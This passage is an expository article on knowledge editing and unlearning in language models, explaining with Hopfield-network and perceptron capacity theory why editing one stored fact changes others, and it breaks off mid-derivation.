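# Memory capacity theory and why editing one fact in a language model changes others

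## Facts, weights, editing and unlearning

A large language model is a neural network that repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word in a text. It learns many facts from a large body of training text and stores them in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, rather than in a table. Knowledge editing means changing a trained model's answer about one chosen fact without retraining it, usually by altering a small part of its weights. Because many facts share the same weights, an edit can also change the model's answers about other facts. Memory capacity theory, which physicists and mathematicians developed for much simpler networks, describes how many items a network can store in shared weights and how much those items interfere with one another.

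A well-known edit makes a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. *But is it really in Rome*, a LessWrong post, tests edits of this kind, mostly on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The edited model writes as if the tower were in Rome only when the prompt contains the words "Eiffel Tower". Without those words, the edit has no apparent effect. The model mentions the Colosseum when prompted about Rome, and still places the tower in Paris when prompted about Paris.

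An edit can also change answers it was not meant to change. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of GPT-2 edited to place the Louvre in Rome. When "Louvre" appeared earlier in the prompt, the model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome", and its score for "Vatican" also rose. In the LessWrong post, an edit changed the source of cheese to cow dung. "Milk" then also became a less likely answer for the other cheeses in the test, such as cheddar and feta, but the French word "fromage" kept its old answer.

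### How a transformer looks up a fact

Editing researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris) or (Eiffel Tower, city, Paris). A prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" supplies the subject and relation, and the model has the fact if it continues with the object. An edit changes only the object. The notation is slightly misleading because a triple can be read equally well from either end, unlike a fact stored in a model. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method used for the edits above. The paper reports that a statement about the Space Needle in Seattle and the same statement with Seattle first need two separate edits, which is why the Colosseum appeared in the earlier example.

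The models in question are transformers, which are stacks of layers. A transformer turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a list of often a thousand numbers or more, and every layer adds to that vector twice. Attention comes first and brings in information from earlier tokens in the text. Then comes a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each token's vector by itself. It has two matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them:

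k = σ(W₁x),  v = W₂k

Here x is the token's vector entering the MLP, the function σ suppresses negative numbers, and v is what the MLP adds. The middle vector k typically has four times as many entries as x, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) analyzes a 16-layer model in which x has 1,024 entries and k has 4,096, so W₂ alone contains about 4.2 million weights. MLPs make up roughly two-thirds of a transformer's parameters.

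In 1972, about 45 years before the transformer, Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson each described networks that use a matrix like W₂ as a memory for many pairs of vectors. Each pair has a key, which serves as the address, and a value, which is the content. Storing the pairs means choosing a matrix W that brings Wkᵢ as close as possible to vᵢ for every pair i. Reading means multiplying W by a key. This is called a linear associative memory, and it spreads each pair over the whole matrix instead of giving it a separate slot.

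Geva and colleagues treated each of the 4,096 middle units in a transformer layer as a separate key-value memory, with its key in the first matrix and its value in the second. Graduate students then read the 25 text fragments that most strongly activated each of 160 randomly chosen units and found a recognisable pattern for every unit. One responded to fragments that ended in "substitutes", another to fragments about television shows. But a typical input activated hundreds of units in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual unit. It would therefore be hard to attribute a fact to a single unit.

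Meng and colleagues returned to the 1972 picture, taking the whole vector k as the key and the whole matrix W₂ as the store. Their evidence that facts are stored there came from a procedure they named causal tracing. They ran the model on a factual prompt and recorded its internal vectors, then ran it again with noise added to the subject's name, which usually spoiled the answer. In further runs they kept the noise but restored one of the recorded vectors, and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. Across 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only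 1.6.

That is good evidence for MLPs in the middle of the stack, but weaker evidence for any particular one. The LessWrong post points out that the tracing restored about ten layers at a time, so it could not single out one layer. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended the editing method to thousands of facts at once and spread each change over consecutive layers, six of them in GPT-J.

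*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) describes recall in much the same way: early attention gathers the parts of a name at the name's last token, the MLPs look up what the model has stored about that name, and late attention picks out the property that the prompt asks for. In "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the lookup therefore takes place before the model has processed "is in the city of". The key represents only the subject, so the value has to carry several of its properties, including the tower's city and presumably its height and builder. Rewriting the value to change the city can also change these other properties. For this reason, ROME's objective includes a term to keep the subject's general description stable.

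### Superposition

Facts about the Eiffel Tower share a bundle, so editing one can change the others. A different subject has its own key, so the edit can affect it only if the two subjects' keys overlap.

A key with 4,096 entries is a direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, which has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. A language model stores facts about many more subjects than that, so some of their keys can't be at right angles. In superposition, a model represents more items than there are dimensions by using directions that are nearly but not exactly at right angles.

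A three-dimensional example shows how a space can store more items than it has dimensions. An icosahedron, the regular solid with twenty triangular faces, has twelve corners. The lines joining opposite corners give six directions through the centre, and any two of them cross at the same angle, about 63 degrees. If each direction represents one item, the space holds six items, though it has room for only three perpendicular directions. Suppose a vector of length 1 along the first line marks the first item as present. The vector measures 1 along its own line and either 0.45 or −0.45 along each of the other five, where perpendicular lines would give 0. This leakage between stored items is called crosstalk. A cut-off at 0.5 still identifies a single item, but when two are present, the leaks can add up to 0.89 along a third line, which is close to the 1 that a real third item would give.

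Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the number of directions that fit into a space with every overlap below some small fixed amount grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. They also showed that small networks learn such arrangements in training. They trained one network to represent five features of its input in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, so the errors from overlap seldom add up, and the network can tolerate them. These networks were tiny, and Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear how much of this carries over to real ones.

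In a memory that works this way, an edit that changes the output for one key also adds part of that change to the output for every key that overlaps with it. Whether this changes another key's answer depends on how large the overlap is and how far the correct answer was ahead of the alternatives before the edit.

### Editing and unlearning

Besides producing the new answer, an edit should meet three requirements, which researchers call generalisation, specificity and fluency. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues use the example of an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to baseball. The model should still give the new answer when the question is reworded (generalisation), still give basketball as the sport of Kobe Bryant and Magic Johnson (specificity), and still write normal prose instead of repeating the word "baseball" (fluency).

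On the test set released with ROME, GPT-2 XL preferred the new object to the old one after almost every edit, and did so for 96.4% of reworded prompts. Results look much worse under evaluations closer to ordinary question answering. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports that in one such evaluation, after single edits meant to correct wrong answers from Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat, the edited models answered correctly only 38.5% of the time, averaged over six methods.

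Ordinary further training doesn't avoid the problem of shared weights. Zucchet and colleagues trained small transformers on invented biographies, then trained them further on biographies of new people. This quickly corrupted what the MLPs had stored about the original people.

Unlearning aims to remove chosen knowledge, or the influence of chosen data, from a trained model. The target might be a private person's details or instructions for making a weapon. The forget set is the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the data on which the model should perform as well as before. An edit comes with a replacement answer, usually a short one, but an unlearning request often has none and may cover a whole subject area without exact boundaries.

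Editing and unlearning are different tasks, but both change the weights that store some facts while other facts depend on the same weights. In their survey *Memory in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) assess the two together. For both tasks, they check whether the target fact is gone, whether neighbouring facts are intact, and whether the model still works on other tasks.

### Two meanings of "ripple effect"

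The literature on editing uses "ripple effect" for two different problems. In the first sense, used by Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, it means the changes that should follow from an edit. If a model is edited to place Rome in France, it should also place the Colosseum there, and it may need to change the language spoken in Rome. Formally, the ripple effect is the set of triples that the model must add, alter or delete to make its facts consistent again. The problem is that these changes often don't happen. Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits, a benchmark of 5,000 edits, and used it to test three editing methods across five models. The methods changed the target fact well but did poorly on most tests of what should follow from it. Putting the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked better.

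Others use "ripple effects" for changes to facts that should have stayed the same. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, apply the term to unwanted side effects, which they attribute mainly to correlations in the model's internal space. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, cite Cohen and colleagues for the term but define it as unintended change. In their example, updating a political fact alters an answer about music. The two facts are not logically related, so any connection between them comes from how the model stores them.

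A definition that covers both uses would be any change an edit makes to the model's answers about other facts. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure both kinds of change in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. They applied five editing methods to GPT-J, one edit at a time. On average, 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed did so. Of the facts that should have stayed the same, 64.7% went from a right answer to a wrong one.

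The second figure is surprisingly high, probably in large part because of which facts were tested. Huang and colleagues checked facts close to the edit, such as a footballer's nationality after a change to his team, which may share a key with the edited fact. Meng and colleagues had checked the same relation for other subjects. In their test, GPT-2 XL gave the true answer a higher probability than the newly inserted one in 78.1% of cases before editing and in 75.4% after a ROME edit.

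Memory capacity theory applies mostly to the unwanted changes that editing a fact causes. It describes what happens to one stored item when another changes. It doesn't cover whether a model edited to place Rome in France must also place the Colosseum there, because that is a matter of inference.

The first question is why edits change unrelated facts, and whether the overlap between keys can predict which facts will change and by how much. The second concerns unlearning, which damages knowledge that was meant to stay and often fails to erase the dangerous knowledge it targets. Does the limited capacity of a shared store explain the failed erasure, or only the damage? The third is how precisely anyone can remove one body of knowledge from a model when the rest of what it has learned depends on the same weights.

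## Crosstalk and capacity in Hopfield networks

The simplest way to fill a linear associative memory is the Hebbian rule, which adds up one matrix for each key-value pair:

W = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ

The outer product vᵢkᵢᵀ is a matrix that turns any vector q into vᵢ multiplied by the dot product kᵢ·q. If all the keys have length 1, reading the memory with key j gives

Wkⱼ = Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢ·kⱼ) = vⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ vᵢ(kᵢ·kⱼ)

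The first term is the right value. The remaining sum is the crosstalk, which adds every other value to the answer in proportion to the overlap between its key and key j.

The keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) both have length 1 and their dot product is 0.6, so reading the first returns v₁ + 0.6v₂. If v₁ stands for Paris and v₂ for Rome, Paris scores 1 and Rome scores 0.6, and a model that picks the highest score correctly answers Paris. Adding a third pair, with the key (0.6, −0.8) and the value Rome, changes what the first key returns to Paris + 1.2 Rome. The model now wrongly answers Rome, although nobody changed the first pair.

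A linear memory given a mixture of two keys returns the same mixture of their values, which is usually meaningless. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, objected to this blending and wanted a memory that would settle on one of the two. His network does this by feeding its output back in as input.

### Hopfield's network

Hopfield's aim was to recover a whole item from a part of it. His example is a journal reference to a paper by Kramers and Wannier, which the memory should complete from "& Wannier, (1941)", and ideally also from the misspelling "Vannier". The key and the value are therefore the same thing, a pattern of N neurons that are each either +1 or −1. (Hopfield used 1 and 0. By his own count, the ±1 version doubles the storage at a given accuracy, and it later became the standard.)

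Every neuron connects to every other. To store P patterns, the Hebbian rule sets the weight between neurons i and j to

wᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σₐ xᵢᵃxⱼᵃ,  wᵢᵢ = 0

where xᵢᵃ is the state of neuron i in pattern a. Two neurons that agree in most patterns get a positive weight, and two that mostly disagree get a negative one. Apart from the zeros on the diagonal, this is the sum of outer products from before, with each pattern as both key and value.

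Retrieval starts from a damaged pattern. One neuron at a time, in random order, takes the sign of its weighted input:

Sᵢ ← sign(Σⱼ wᵢⱼSⱼ)

The lecture notes *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) work through a network of four neurons that stores only (1, −1, −1, 1). The update corrects the first neuron if it starts out wrong, but if three of the four neurons start out wrong, the network settles on (−1, 1, 1, −1), the stored pattern with every sign flipped. Flipping every sign leaves each product xᵢᵃxⱼᵃ unchanged, so when the Hebbian rule stores a pattern, it also stores the flipped one.

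Hopfield proved that the updating always comes to rest. He defined an energy for each state of the network:

E = −½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼSᵢSⱼ

When neuron i flips, the energy changes by 2Sᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼSⱼ, where Sᵢ is its old state. A neuron flips only if its input has the opposite sign to its old state, so every flip lowers the energy. Because the network has finitely many states, the energy can't keep falling forever, and the network stops in a local minimum, a state whose energy no single flip can lower. The proof requires wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ, which holds for Hebbian weights.

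A stored pattern is retrievable if one of these minima lies at the pattern or very near it. Crosstalk decides whether it does. Set the network to pattern b and look at the input to neuron i:

Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼᵇ ≈ xᵢᵇ + (1/N) Σₐ≠ᵦ Σⱼ xᵢᵃxⱼᵃxⱼᵇ

Here β stands for b in the subscript of the sum. The first term is the correct state, with size 1. If the patterns are random, the double sum has about NP terms, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, so its mean is zero and its standard deviation is about √(NP). Dividing by N gives the crosstalk a standard deviation of about √(P/N), the square root of the load.

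The neuron goes wrong only if the crosstalk pushes against the correct state and is larger than 1. In a large network the crosstalk follows a bell curve, so the probability of this is

p = ½[1 − erf(√(N/2P))]

where erf is the error function of statistics. Cruciani (2022), in *On the capacity of neural networks*, tabulates the result: about 0.1% of neurons go wrong at a load of 0.1, and 16% at a load of 1. The number of neurons matters only through its ratio to the number of patterns.

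### Three answers to "how many patterns?"

Hopfield simulated networks of 30 and 100 neurons. When he stored 5 random patterns in 100 neurons, nearly all were stable. When he stored 15, about half drifted to states with fewer than five wrong neurons, and the rest ended in quite different states. He concluded that a network of N neurons can hold about 0.15N patterns before recall becomes seriously unreliable.

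Others soon proved a much lower limit, N/(2 ln N), which shrinks relative to N as the network grows. It is lower than the earlier limit because it requires patterns to be recalled with no wrong neurons.

The logarithm comes from the formula for p. At low load, p is roughly e^(−N/2P), ignoring a slowly varying factor, so the expected number of errors in a pattern of N neurons is about N·e^(−N/2P). This is below one when N/2P is larger than ln N, or P is below N/(2 ln N). If every neuron in every pattern must be right, there are NP chances of an error instead of N. Since P is nearly proportional to N, the logarithm roughly doubles and the limit falls to N/(4 ln N). *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory* (1987) proved both limits with methods from coding theory. Komlos and Paturi (1988), in *Convergence Results in an Associative Memory Model*, added that below N/(4 ln N) the network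 also repairs damaged patterns, up to a number of errors proportional to N, whichever neurons they affect.

Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, calculated how many patterns the network can store if a few errors are acceptable. They used the mathematics of spin glasses, magnetic materials in which the atoms pull on one another in conflicting directions. Up to a load of 0.138 patterns per neuron, the network has a stable state very close to each stored pattern. At that limit, only about 1.5% of the neurons differ from the pattern, and the share falls very quickly at lower loads.

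| Criterion | Largest number of random patterns | For N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Each pattern comes back with a few wrong neurons | 0.138N | 138 |
| Most patterns come back exactly | N/(2 ln N) | 72 |
| Every pattern comes back exactly | N/(4 ln N) | 36 |

With 72 patterns, the formula for p gives an average of 0.1 wrong neurons per pattern after the first update, so about nine in ten patterns have no wrong neurons. With 138 patterns, the formula gives an average of between three and four, and this grows to about 15 by the time the network stops changing.

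These limits depend on the Hebbian rule. The best possible weights could store up to 2N random patterns, according to *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025). Hebbian storage also makes poor use of the detail in its weights. When Hopfield discarded most of that detail by keeping only each weight's sign, the number of patterns stored at a given error rate fell by only about a third, to 2/π of its original value.

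### What happens past the limit

A Hopfield network fails almost completely, rather than gradually, when it stores slightly too many patterns. In an example from *Machine learning with neural networks*, a network of 1,000 neurons retrieves 137 patterns reliably, but with one or two more its output no longer resembles any of them. Amit and colleagues found the same jump in their equations, where the solution close to a stored pattern disappears abruptly as the load passes 0.138.

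The cause is feedback. A wrong neuron sends the wrong signal to all the others, which makes further errors more likely. At low load, the correct signal is strong enough that the first few errors cause hardly any more. Near the limit, each error sets off others. *Learning About Learning* (2026) describes how one unstable neuron can start an avalanche that ruins the whole recall. Random patterns all fail together because each has the same amount of crosstalk from the rest.

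The jump is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large network. In Hopfield's 100-neuron network, half the patterns were still usable at a load of 0.15. When he overloaded the network 25-fold, with 500 patterns, none was stable. Stored patterns could usually still be distinguished from unfamiliar ones, though, because fewer neurons changed state in the first moments after a stored pattern was presented. So the weights can still hold traces of a pattern that the network can't recall.

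A transformer's MLP, the part of each layer that seems to hold facts, multiplies its key by W₂ once and doesn't feed the result back into the same matrix. The error after one update therefore describes such a layer better than the error after an avalanche. The one-update error rises gradually, from 0.1% at a load of 0.1 to 1% at 0.185 and 16% at 1. Later layers use the output of earlier ones, so errors could build up from layer to layer, but Hopfield's theory doesn't describe that case.

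### Patterns that resemble one another

Everything so far assumes random patterns, whose overlaps are small and as often negative as positive, but facts are not random in this way. Hopfield tested the simplest exception by storing seven random patterns in 100 neurons, along with an eighth that closely resembled one of them. Two random patterns differ in about 50 neurons, which gives a dot-product overlap near zero. When the two similar patterns differed in 30 neurons (an overlap of 0.4), both usually remained stable. At 20 differences (0.6), the network usually kept two separate states, but neither exactly matched its stored pattern. At 10 differences (0.8), the two often merged into one.

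Crosstalk is worse when all the patterns have something in common. Suppose each neuron is +1 in three quarters of the patterns, so its average state is 0.5. Two patterns then have an average overlap of 0.25. Each additional pattern contributes an average of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 to the crosstalk at every neuron, always in the direction of +1. Eight other patterns contribute 1, enough to cancel the correct signal at a neuron that should be −1. This limit of about nine patterns does not depend on the number of neurons. Shared crosstalk grows in proportion to P, whereas random crosstalk partly cancels and grows with the square root of P.

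The keys in a transformer layer are probably closer to this second case than to random signs, since the function σ suppresses negative entries and so makes most overlaps positive. This is a good reason not to apply the figure of 0.138 directly to language models. *Dynamic Capacity Estimation in Hopfield Networks* (2017) argues that even in Hopfield networks, crosstalk varies so much with the bias and correlation of the patterns that a fixed formula often predicts the capacity badly. It proposes measuring the crosstalk as patterns are added and stopping before any are lost.

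Merging is sometimes useful. A Hebbian network that has stored many similar patterns can form a stable state for what they have in common, even if that exact pattern was never stored. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) works out when these prototypes appear and argues that they make a nearly full memory more useful. That seems right for a memory of categories, but prototypes are less helpful for recalling individual facts, such as which of two similar people was born in Rome.

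### The projection rule

If overlap between keys causes the trouble, an obvious remedy is to correct for it. The projection rule, or pseudo-inverse rule, does this exactly. Put the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K and the values as the columns of V. The rule sets

W = V(KᵀK)⁻¹Kᵀ

The matrix KᵀK contains the dot products of all pairs of keys, and its inverse cancels them. Multiplying out gives WK = V, so every key returns its own value with no crosstalk. This requires only that no key is a weighted sum of the others.

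For the keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the rule attaches v₁ to the corrected vector (1, −0.75) and v₂ to (0, 1.25):

W = v₁(1, −0.75) + v₂(0, 1.25)

The first corrected vector has a dot product of 1 with the first key and 0 with the second, and the second corrected vector has the reverse. Reading the memory with the first key now returns only v₁.

This correction makes the output more sensitive to errors in the key. In the example, both corrected vectors have length 1.25, so a random error in the key causes an output error 25% larger than under the Hebbian rule. If the two keys had an overlap of 0.99, the output error would be about seven times as large, so more similar keys require more precise inputs to keep their values apart.

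In a Hopfield network, the projection rule makes any N independent patterns stable, a load of 1 instead of 0.138. But with N patterns, W is the identity matrix, which leaves every possible state unchanged, so the network can't repair a corrupted pattern. Useful loads are therefore below 1. Venkatesh and Psaltis (1989), in *Capacities in Associative Neural Networks*, studied a more general method that builds the weights to have a chosen spectrum, meaning chosen amplification factors along particular directions. In the projection rule, the factor is 1 for every stored pattern and 0 for anything at right angles to all of them.

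The rule also lacks a convenience of Hebbian storage, which can add a pair using only that pair. A new key changes the corrected vectors of all the old keys it overlaps with, so adding it requires the other keys, or at least a summary of their overlaps. Several modern editing methods rely on such a summary.

### Sparse patterns and sharper energies

Another remedy is to use sparse patterns, in which only a small fraction f of the neurons is active. After subtracting each neuron's average activity, the variance of the crosstalk is proportional to f(1 − f), because a mostly silent neuron receives little crosstalk from most of the other patterns. With 5% of neurons active instead of half, the network holds about five times as many patterns at the same error rate per neuron. But each pattern carries about 0.29 bits per neuron instead of 1, so the total information stored rises by only about half.

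Dense associative memories change the energy function instead. Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield introduced them in 2016. Up to constants, the energy of the original network is minus the sum of the squared overlaps between the current state and each stored pattern. A dense memory replaces the square with a steeper function F:

E = −Σₐ F(xᵃ·S)

Suppose F is the n-th power. When the network is in one of its patterns, the overlap with that pattern is N, and the pull towards it is proportional to Nⁿ⁻¹. The overlaps with the other patterns are about √N each, and their pulls have random signs and add up to about √P·N^((n−1)/2). The ratio of noise to signal is therefore √(P/Nⁿ⁻¹). For n = 2 this is the familiar √(P/N). For n = 3 the number of patterns can grow as N², and an exponential F makes the capacity exponential in N. *Long Sequence Hopfield Memory* (2023) starts its analysis of dense networks from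 the classical crosstalk calculation.

These larger capacities require more weights. With n = 3, the network needs a weight for every group of three neurons, about N³/6, to hold some multiple of N² patterns of N bits, so it stores no more bits per weight than with n = 2. Such a memory can also be written as a network with a separate unit for each pattern, but then every new pattern needs new weights, and the memory is no longer a shared store of fixed size. A steep energy function makes it easier to pick out one stored item among many, but it doesn't allow a given number of weights to hold unlimited facts.

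### Unlearning in 1983

Besides the stored patterns, a Hopfield network has other stable states, including the patterns' mirror images and mixtures such as the majority vote of three patterns. Each of the three agrees with the vote in three quarters of the neurons, an overlap of 0.5. The input to each neuron is therefore half the sum of the three patterns plus crosstalk. At low load the sign of this input matches the majority vote, so the mixture is stable. Such unwanted stable states are called spurious states, and their number grows exponentially with the number of stored patterns. Hopfield stored five patterns in a network of 30 neurons and ran it from random starting states. About 85% of the runs ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image, 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning, and the rest ended very near a stored pattern.

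In 1983 Hopfield, David Feinstein and Richard Palmer proposed a way to weaken spurious states, and named it "unlearning". Takeuchi, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Analysis of the Hopfield Model Incorporating the Effects of Unlearning*, describe the procedure. Start the network in a random state and let it settle. Then apply the Hebbian rule in reverse to the state S in which it came to rest:

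wᵢⱼ ← wᵢⱼ − εSᵢSⱼ

Here ε is a small positive number. Each step raises the energy of the state the network has just reached, and the procedure repeats this many times from new random states. The idea was motivated by the biological hypothesis that dreaming sleep clears the brain of parasitic memories.

The unlearning procedure never checks whether a resting state is spurious. *A relativistic extension of Hopfield neural networks via the mechanical analogy* (2018) gives the usual justification that spurious states far outnumber the stored patterns, so a random start will probably end in one. That is plausible for a large network with many patterns. In Hopfield's network of 30 neurons and five patterns, most random starts led to stored patterns, and unlearning would have weakened those too. The method therefore uses small steps, and not too many of them.

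Takeuchi and colleagues analysed a variant that replaces the random starts with an estimate of how the neurons vary together when the network is very noisy. This variant subtracts most along the directions that the stored patterns share most strongly. At one setting, their theory gives a capacity of 0.272N, about twice the usual value. They simulated networks of up to 5,000 neurons but started each one in the pattern it was supposed to retrieve, so they tested whether the pattern is stable but not whether the network can recover it from a damaged copy.

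*Dreaming neural networks* (2018) describes a later unlearning rule that raises the capacity to N patterns, the same as under the projection rule, and compares it with Kohonen's earlier approach. Both rules reduce the influence of what the patterns have in common, unlearning in many small steps and the projection rule by inverting a matrix.

The 1983 procedure has almost the opposite purpose to unlearning in a language model. It weakens states that were never stored, to improve recall of the stored patterns. Removing a stored pattern from a Hebbian network is easier. Subtracting the pattern's outer product leaves the weights exactly as they would have been without it, and the other patterns then have slightly less crosstalk. This requires knowing the exact pattern and knowing that the Hebbian rule stored it at full strength. Under the projection rule, the same subtraction would leave errors,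 because the weights also contain corrections for the pattern's overlap with every other pattern.

### Memories that overwrite themselves

A Hebbian network that keeps receiving new patterns eventually exceeds its capacity and loses all of them, including the newest. Hopfield prevented this by restricting each weight to whole numbers from −3 to 3. Each new pattern moved a weight up or down by one, but a weight already at 3 could not increase further. The network then retained its most recent patterns, with slightly more noise, and lost the older ones. Hopfield judged the limit of 3 about right for 100 neurons, though a wider range lets the network retain older patterns.

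In 1986 Giorgio Parisi, and separately Jean-Pierre Nadal and colleagues, studied memories of this type. Nadal's group compared them to palimpsests, parchments that scribes scraped clean and wrote on again. A simpler scheme shows why they never overload. In a network of 1,000 neurons, every weight shrinks by 2% whenever a new pattern arrives. The signal from a pattern starts at 1 and fades to 0.98ᵗ after t further patterns. The crosstalk from all earlier patterns fades in the same way, so it levels off at a standard deviation of about 0.16 instead of growing without limit. The newest pattern is six times as strong as this noise. After 50 more patterns it is only 2.3 times as strong, and after 100 it is weaker than the noise.

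Such a memory can keep learning indefinitely because it loses old patterns gradually rather than all at once. It loses them according to age alone, regardless of their importance or similarity to the new pattern, so the only way to keep an old pattern is to store it again.

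## The best possible storage: perceptrons, margins and fact memories

The best weights can store many more patterns than the 0.138N that the Hebbian rule allows, and we can find out how many by looking at one neuron at a time. Whether a neuron keeps its correct state depends only on the weights leading into it, so if wᵢⱼ need not equal wⱼᵢ, the storage problem for N neurons splits into N separate problems.

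Each of these is a perceptron problem. A perceptron multiplies its N inputs by N weights, adds the results and outputs the sign of the sum. The problem is whether any one set of weights produces the required sign for each of P input patterns.

### Cover's count

There are 2^P ways to assign signs to P patterns. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many of them a perceptron can produce. The perceptron's weights define a flat surface through the origin (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), and a pattern's sign depends on which side of the surface it lies. The count requires only that the patterns are in general position. Orhan (2014) defines this in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* as every set of N or fewer patterns being linearly independent, which means that no pattern in such a set is a weighted sum of the others in it.

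The proof adds one pattern at a time. Let C(P, N) be the number of sign assignments that N weights can produce for P patterns. Each of these assignments leaves at least one possible sign for a new pattern. It leaves both signs possible if the surface can swing through the new pattern without crossing an old one. This is true of C(P, N − 1) assignments, because forcing the surface through a given point uses up one dimension of freedom. Hence

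C(P + 1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N − 1)

and, starting from a single pattern,

C(P, N) = 2 Σₖ (P − 1 choose k),  with k running from 0 to N − 1

A perceptron with two inputs and an adjustable threshold has three weights, counting the threshold. Each input can be on or off, which makes four patterns, and by the formula the perceptron can produce C(4, 3) = 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 assignments. The two it cannot produce are "exactly one input is on" and its opposite. Cruciani shows that the four inequalities the first one places on the weights contradict one another.

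A perceptron with N weights can produce every assignment for P patterns as long as P is no larger than N. At P = 2N it can produce exactly half of them, and for large N this fraction falls steeply around that point. With 1,000 weights, a perceptron has about a one in a million chance of being unable to produce a random assignment for 1,800 patterns, and about a one in 100,000 chance of being able to produce one for 2,200 patterns. The limit for random patterns is therefore 2N, more than 14 times what the Hebbian rule achieves.

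### Gardner's volume of solutions

Cover's count shows whether suitable weights exist, but not how securely they hold the patterns. If a neuron's input is barely on the right side of zero, a small disturbance will flip it. A stricter requirement is that the input exceed zero by some margin κ. Scale the weights of a neuron so that their squares add up to N, and require for every pattern a

xᵢᵃ Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼᵃ / √N > κ

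With this scaling, the left side has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when the weights are random, so κ is measured in standard deviations. A larger margin also lets a Hopfield network recover a pattern from a more damaged copy.

In 1987 and 1988 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner calculated the largest load at which any weights meet this requirement. Her method treats every possible set of weights as a point on a sphere and asks what fraction of the sphere satisfies all P constraints. At κ = 0, each pattern rules out half of the sphere, and the solutions are what remains after all P cuts. Gardner tracked the typical overlap q between two solutions picked at random. At q = 0 they are at right angles, and as q approaches 1 they become nearly identical. The capacity is the load at which q reaches 1 and the volume of solutions falls to nothing:

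P/N = 1 / [(1 + κ²)Φ(κ) + κφ(κ)]

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and Φ(κ) is the probability that a standard normal number is below κ. The capacity is 2 at κ = 0, which agrees with Cover's result, and falls to about 0.96 at κ = 0.5 and 0.52 at κ = 1. A neuron with 1,000 weights can hold 2,000 patterns with no margin, but only about 520 with a margin of 1.

Gardner used the replica method, a technique from spin glass theory that gives reliable answers but isn't a proof. Shcherbina and Tirozzi later proved her result in *Rigorous Solution of the Gardner Problem*. Stojnic (2013) found a simpler derivation in *Another look at the Gardner problem*, which also suggests a way to read the formula. Under random weights, each pattern's score follows a standard normal distribution. The denominator of the formula is the average squared shortfall below κ, counting zero for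 patterns that clear the margin. N weights can make up a total squared shortfall of about N. At κ = 0, half the patterns fall short and the average squared shortfall is 1/2, so the capacity is two patterns per weight.

At the Hebbian limit of 0.138N patterns, the best weights can store every pattern without a higher average score than Hebbian weights, by making the scores more even. Hebbian weights at this load give an average score of 2.7 in these units, with a standard deviation of 1, so a few scores fall below zero. Gardner's formula allows a margin of 2.5 for every pattern at the same load.

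Such weights are also easy to find. The set of solutions is convex, meaning that a straight line between two solutions never leaves the set. Mézard (1989) writes in *The space of interactions in neural networks* that good learning algorithms reach the limit of 2N and can even find the largest possible margin. He derived Gardner's result differently, by adding a single pattern or a single weight to a large system and working out how the rest adjusts. When he added a weight, only patterns with scores already close to κ restricted it.

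### When one answer must beat all the others

A perceptron chooses between two answers, but a language model chooses among thousands. Two papers from 2026 extend the theory to this case, Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, and Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*. Let p now stand for the number of facts. Each fact has a key kᵢ and a value uᵢ, all of them independent random vectors with d entries, and a single d-by-d matrix W has to hold them all. The score of answer j for key i is

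sⱼᵢ = uⱼ·(Wkᵢ)

The memory holds fact i if sᵢᵢ, the score for the right value, is larger than every other score for the same key. The output doesn't have to equal the value, as it had to in Kohonen's memory.

Barnfield and colleagues proved that the capacity of the best weights lies at

p ln p / d² = 1/2

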